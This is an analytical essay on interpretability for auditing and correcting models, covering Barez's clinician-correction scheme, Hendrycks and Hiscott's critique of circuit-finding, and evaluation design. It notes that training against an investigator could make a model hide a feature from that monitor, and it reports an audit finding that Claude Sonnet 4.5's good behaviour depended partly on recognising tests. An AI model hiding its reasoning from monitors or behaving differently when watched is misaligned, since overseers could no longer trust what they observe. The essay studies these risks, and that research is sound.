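In one of Barez's examples, a doctor asks a model whether a patient should have surgery. The process would then work like this:

1. The doctor asks which biological factors the model considered.
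2. The agent passes the question to an "investigator", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
3. The investigator replies that the patient's cardiovascular condition and age mattered most, but that hair colour also played a part.
4. The doctor says that hair colour should not matter.
5. The agent turns this into a training target. When asked whether hair colour is influencing the decision, the investigator should answer "no", and the system adjusts the medical model's weights to produce that answer.
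6. The system checks the correction on other cases and looks for side effects.

The fifth step carries the same risk as training a model against a probe. The model could keep using hair colour but start representing it in a way the investigator can't read. Asking the same investigator to confirm the correction, as Barez suggests, wouldn't reveal this. Barez's other proposals, testing varied patients and looking for information the model might use as a substitute, are better checks. The most direct check would be to change only the hair colour in a set of patient records and compare the recommendations, which doesn't require access to activations.

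Corrections would be permanent and affect later patients, so a doctor's mistake could spread. Another of Barez's examples unintentionally shows this danger. A patient is coughing and breathless after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model gave the flight little weight, and Barez presents jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. But jet lag doesn't cause breathlessness, which after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs. A doctor could be right that the flight mattered but still teach the model a dangerous mistake.

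Barez acknowledges that experts may disagree, that separate corrections may combine badly, and that a model may absorb its experts' blind spots. Having an auditor review each correction before it affects other patients would be safer. A hospital should also get legal advice first, because under the AI Act a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties.

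The agenda has a good standard for explanations, which is whether they help experts find errors. Barez proposes planting errors in a model's predictions and comparing how many of them experts catch with the new explanations, no explanation, reasoning text or saliency maps. Researchers would also count false alarms and time how quickly experts found the errors. After a correction, they would test whether it worked on new cases, damaged other abilities or wore off.

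This plan has no results yet, and the clinical trials give little reason to assume that explanations will help doctors catch errors. A convincing trial would have to be fairly large. If doctors caught 40% of errors without explanations, and researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, each group would have to judge about 385 wrong predictions. The actual number would be higher, because judgements by the same doctor tend to be alike. By comparison, the radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning text made only 92 judgements of wrong diagnoses.

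Barez allows simulated experts in some tests. They would be cheaper, but they couldn't show whether real doctors become overconfident. For the largest models, the full process may also require too much computation to run during a consultation.

### Whether circuits are the wrong thing to explain

Both proposals assume that researchers can find parts of a model that explain its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing individual molecules.

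One of their arguments is that a short explanation must leave a lot out. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can easily absorb takes up about a kilobyte, around a billion times less. If so little text could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably build a much smaller model. They expect a short explanation to lose the unusual cases, where many of the risks arise.

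They also consider the field's record poor. One kind of saliency map barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A neuron in BERT, an older language model, seemed to respond to one type of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components responsible for one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

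The argument about size is a convincing objection to a short explanation of an entire model, but the applicant only needs to know about one refusal, and an auditor may only need to know whether nationality affects refusals. Answers to such questions can be short and true even if nobody can summarise the whole model. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because auditors most need to find those cases. A coverage estimate would help only if the auditor's tests included them.

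Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many of a model's neurons and can strengthen or suppress characteristics such as honesty. The trait displays shown to chatbot users are based on much the same idea. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection therefore applies mainly to relying on circuits, as the auditing proposal does, and much less to probes and activation monitors.

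The best reply is that tests of behaviour can't always reveal why a model behaves well. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that audits, certification, insurance and procurement need verifiable evidence about what causes a model's behaviour, to check its internal alignment as well as its outward compliance. The paper wasn't responding directly to Hendrycks and Hiscott, but Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports its argument, because researchers had to change the model's activations to show that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the tests.

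Most of the directions used in that audit were sparse autoencoder features, so a method that Hendrycks and Hiscott consider a disappointment contributed to a useful finding. The rest came from subtracting activations, which is closer to the approach they prefer. The audit is good evidence that examining a model's internals can help answer a specific question, but it didn't require a complete account of how the model works.

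Parts of the auditing proposal would remain useful even if nobody learned to find circuits in large models. Lending specialists could still define what the loan model must not do, and auditors could test it by changing one detail of an application at a time.
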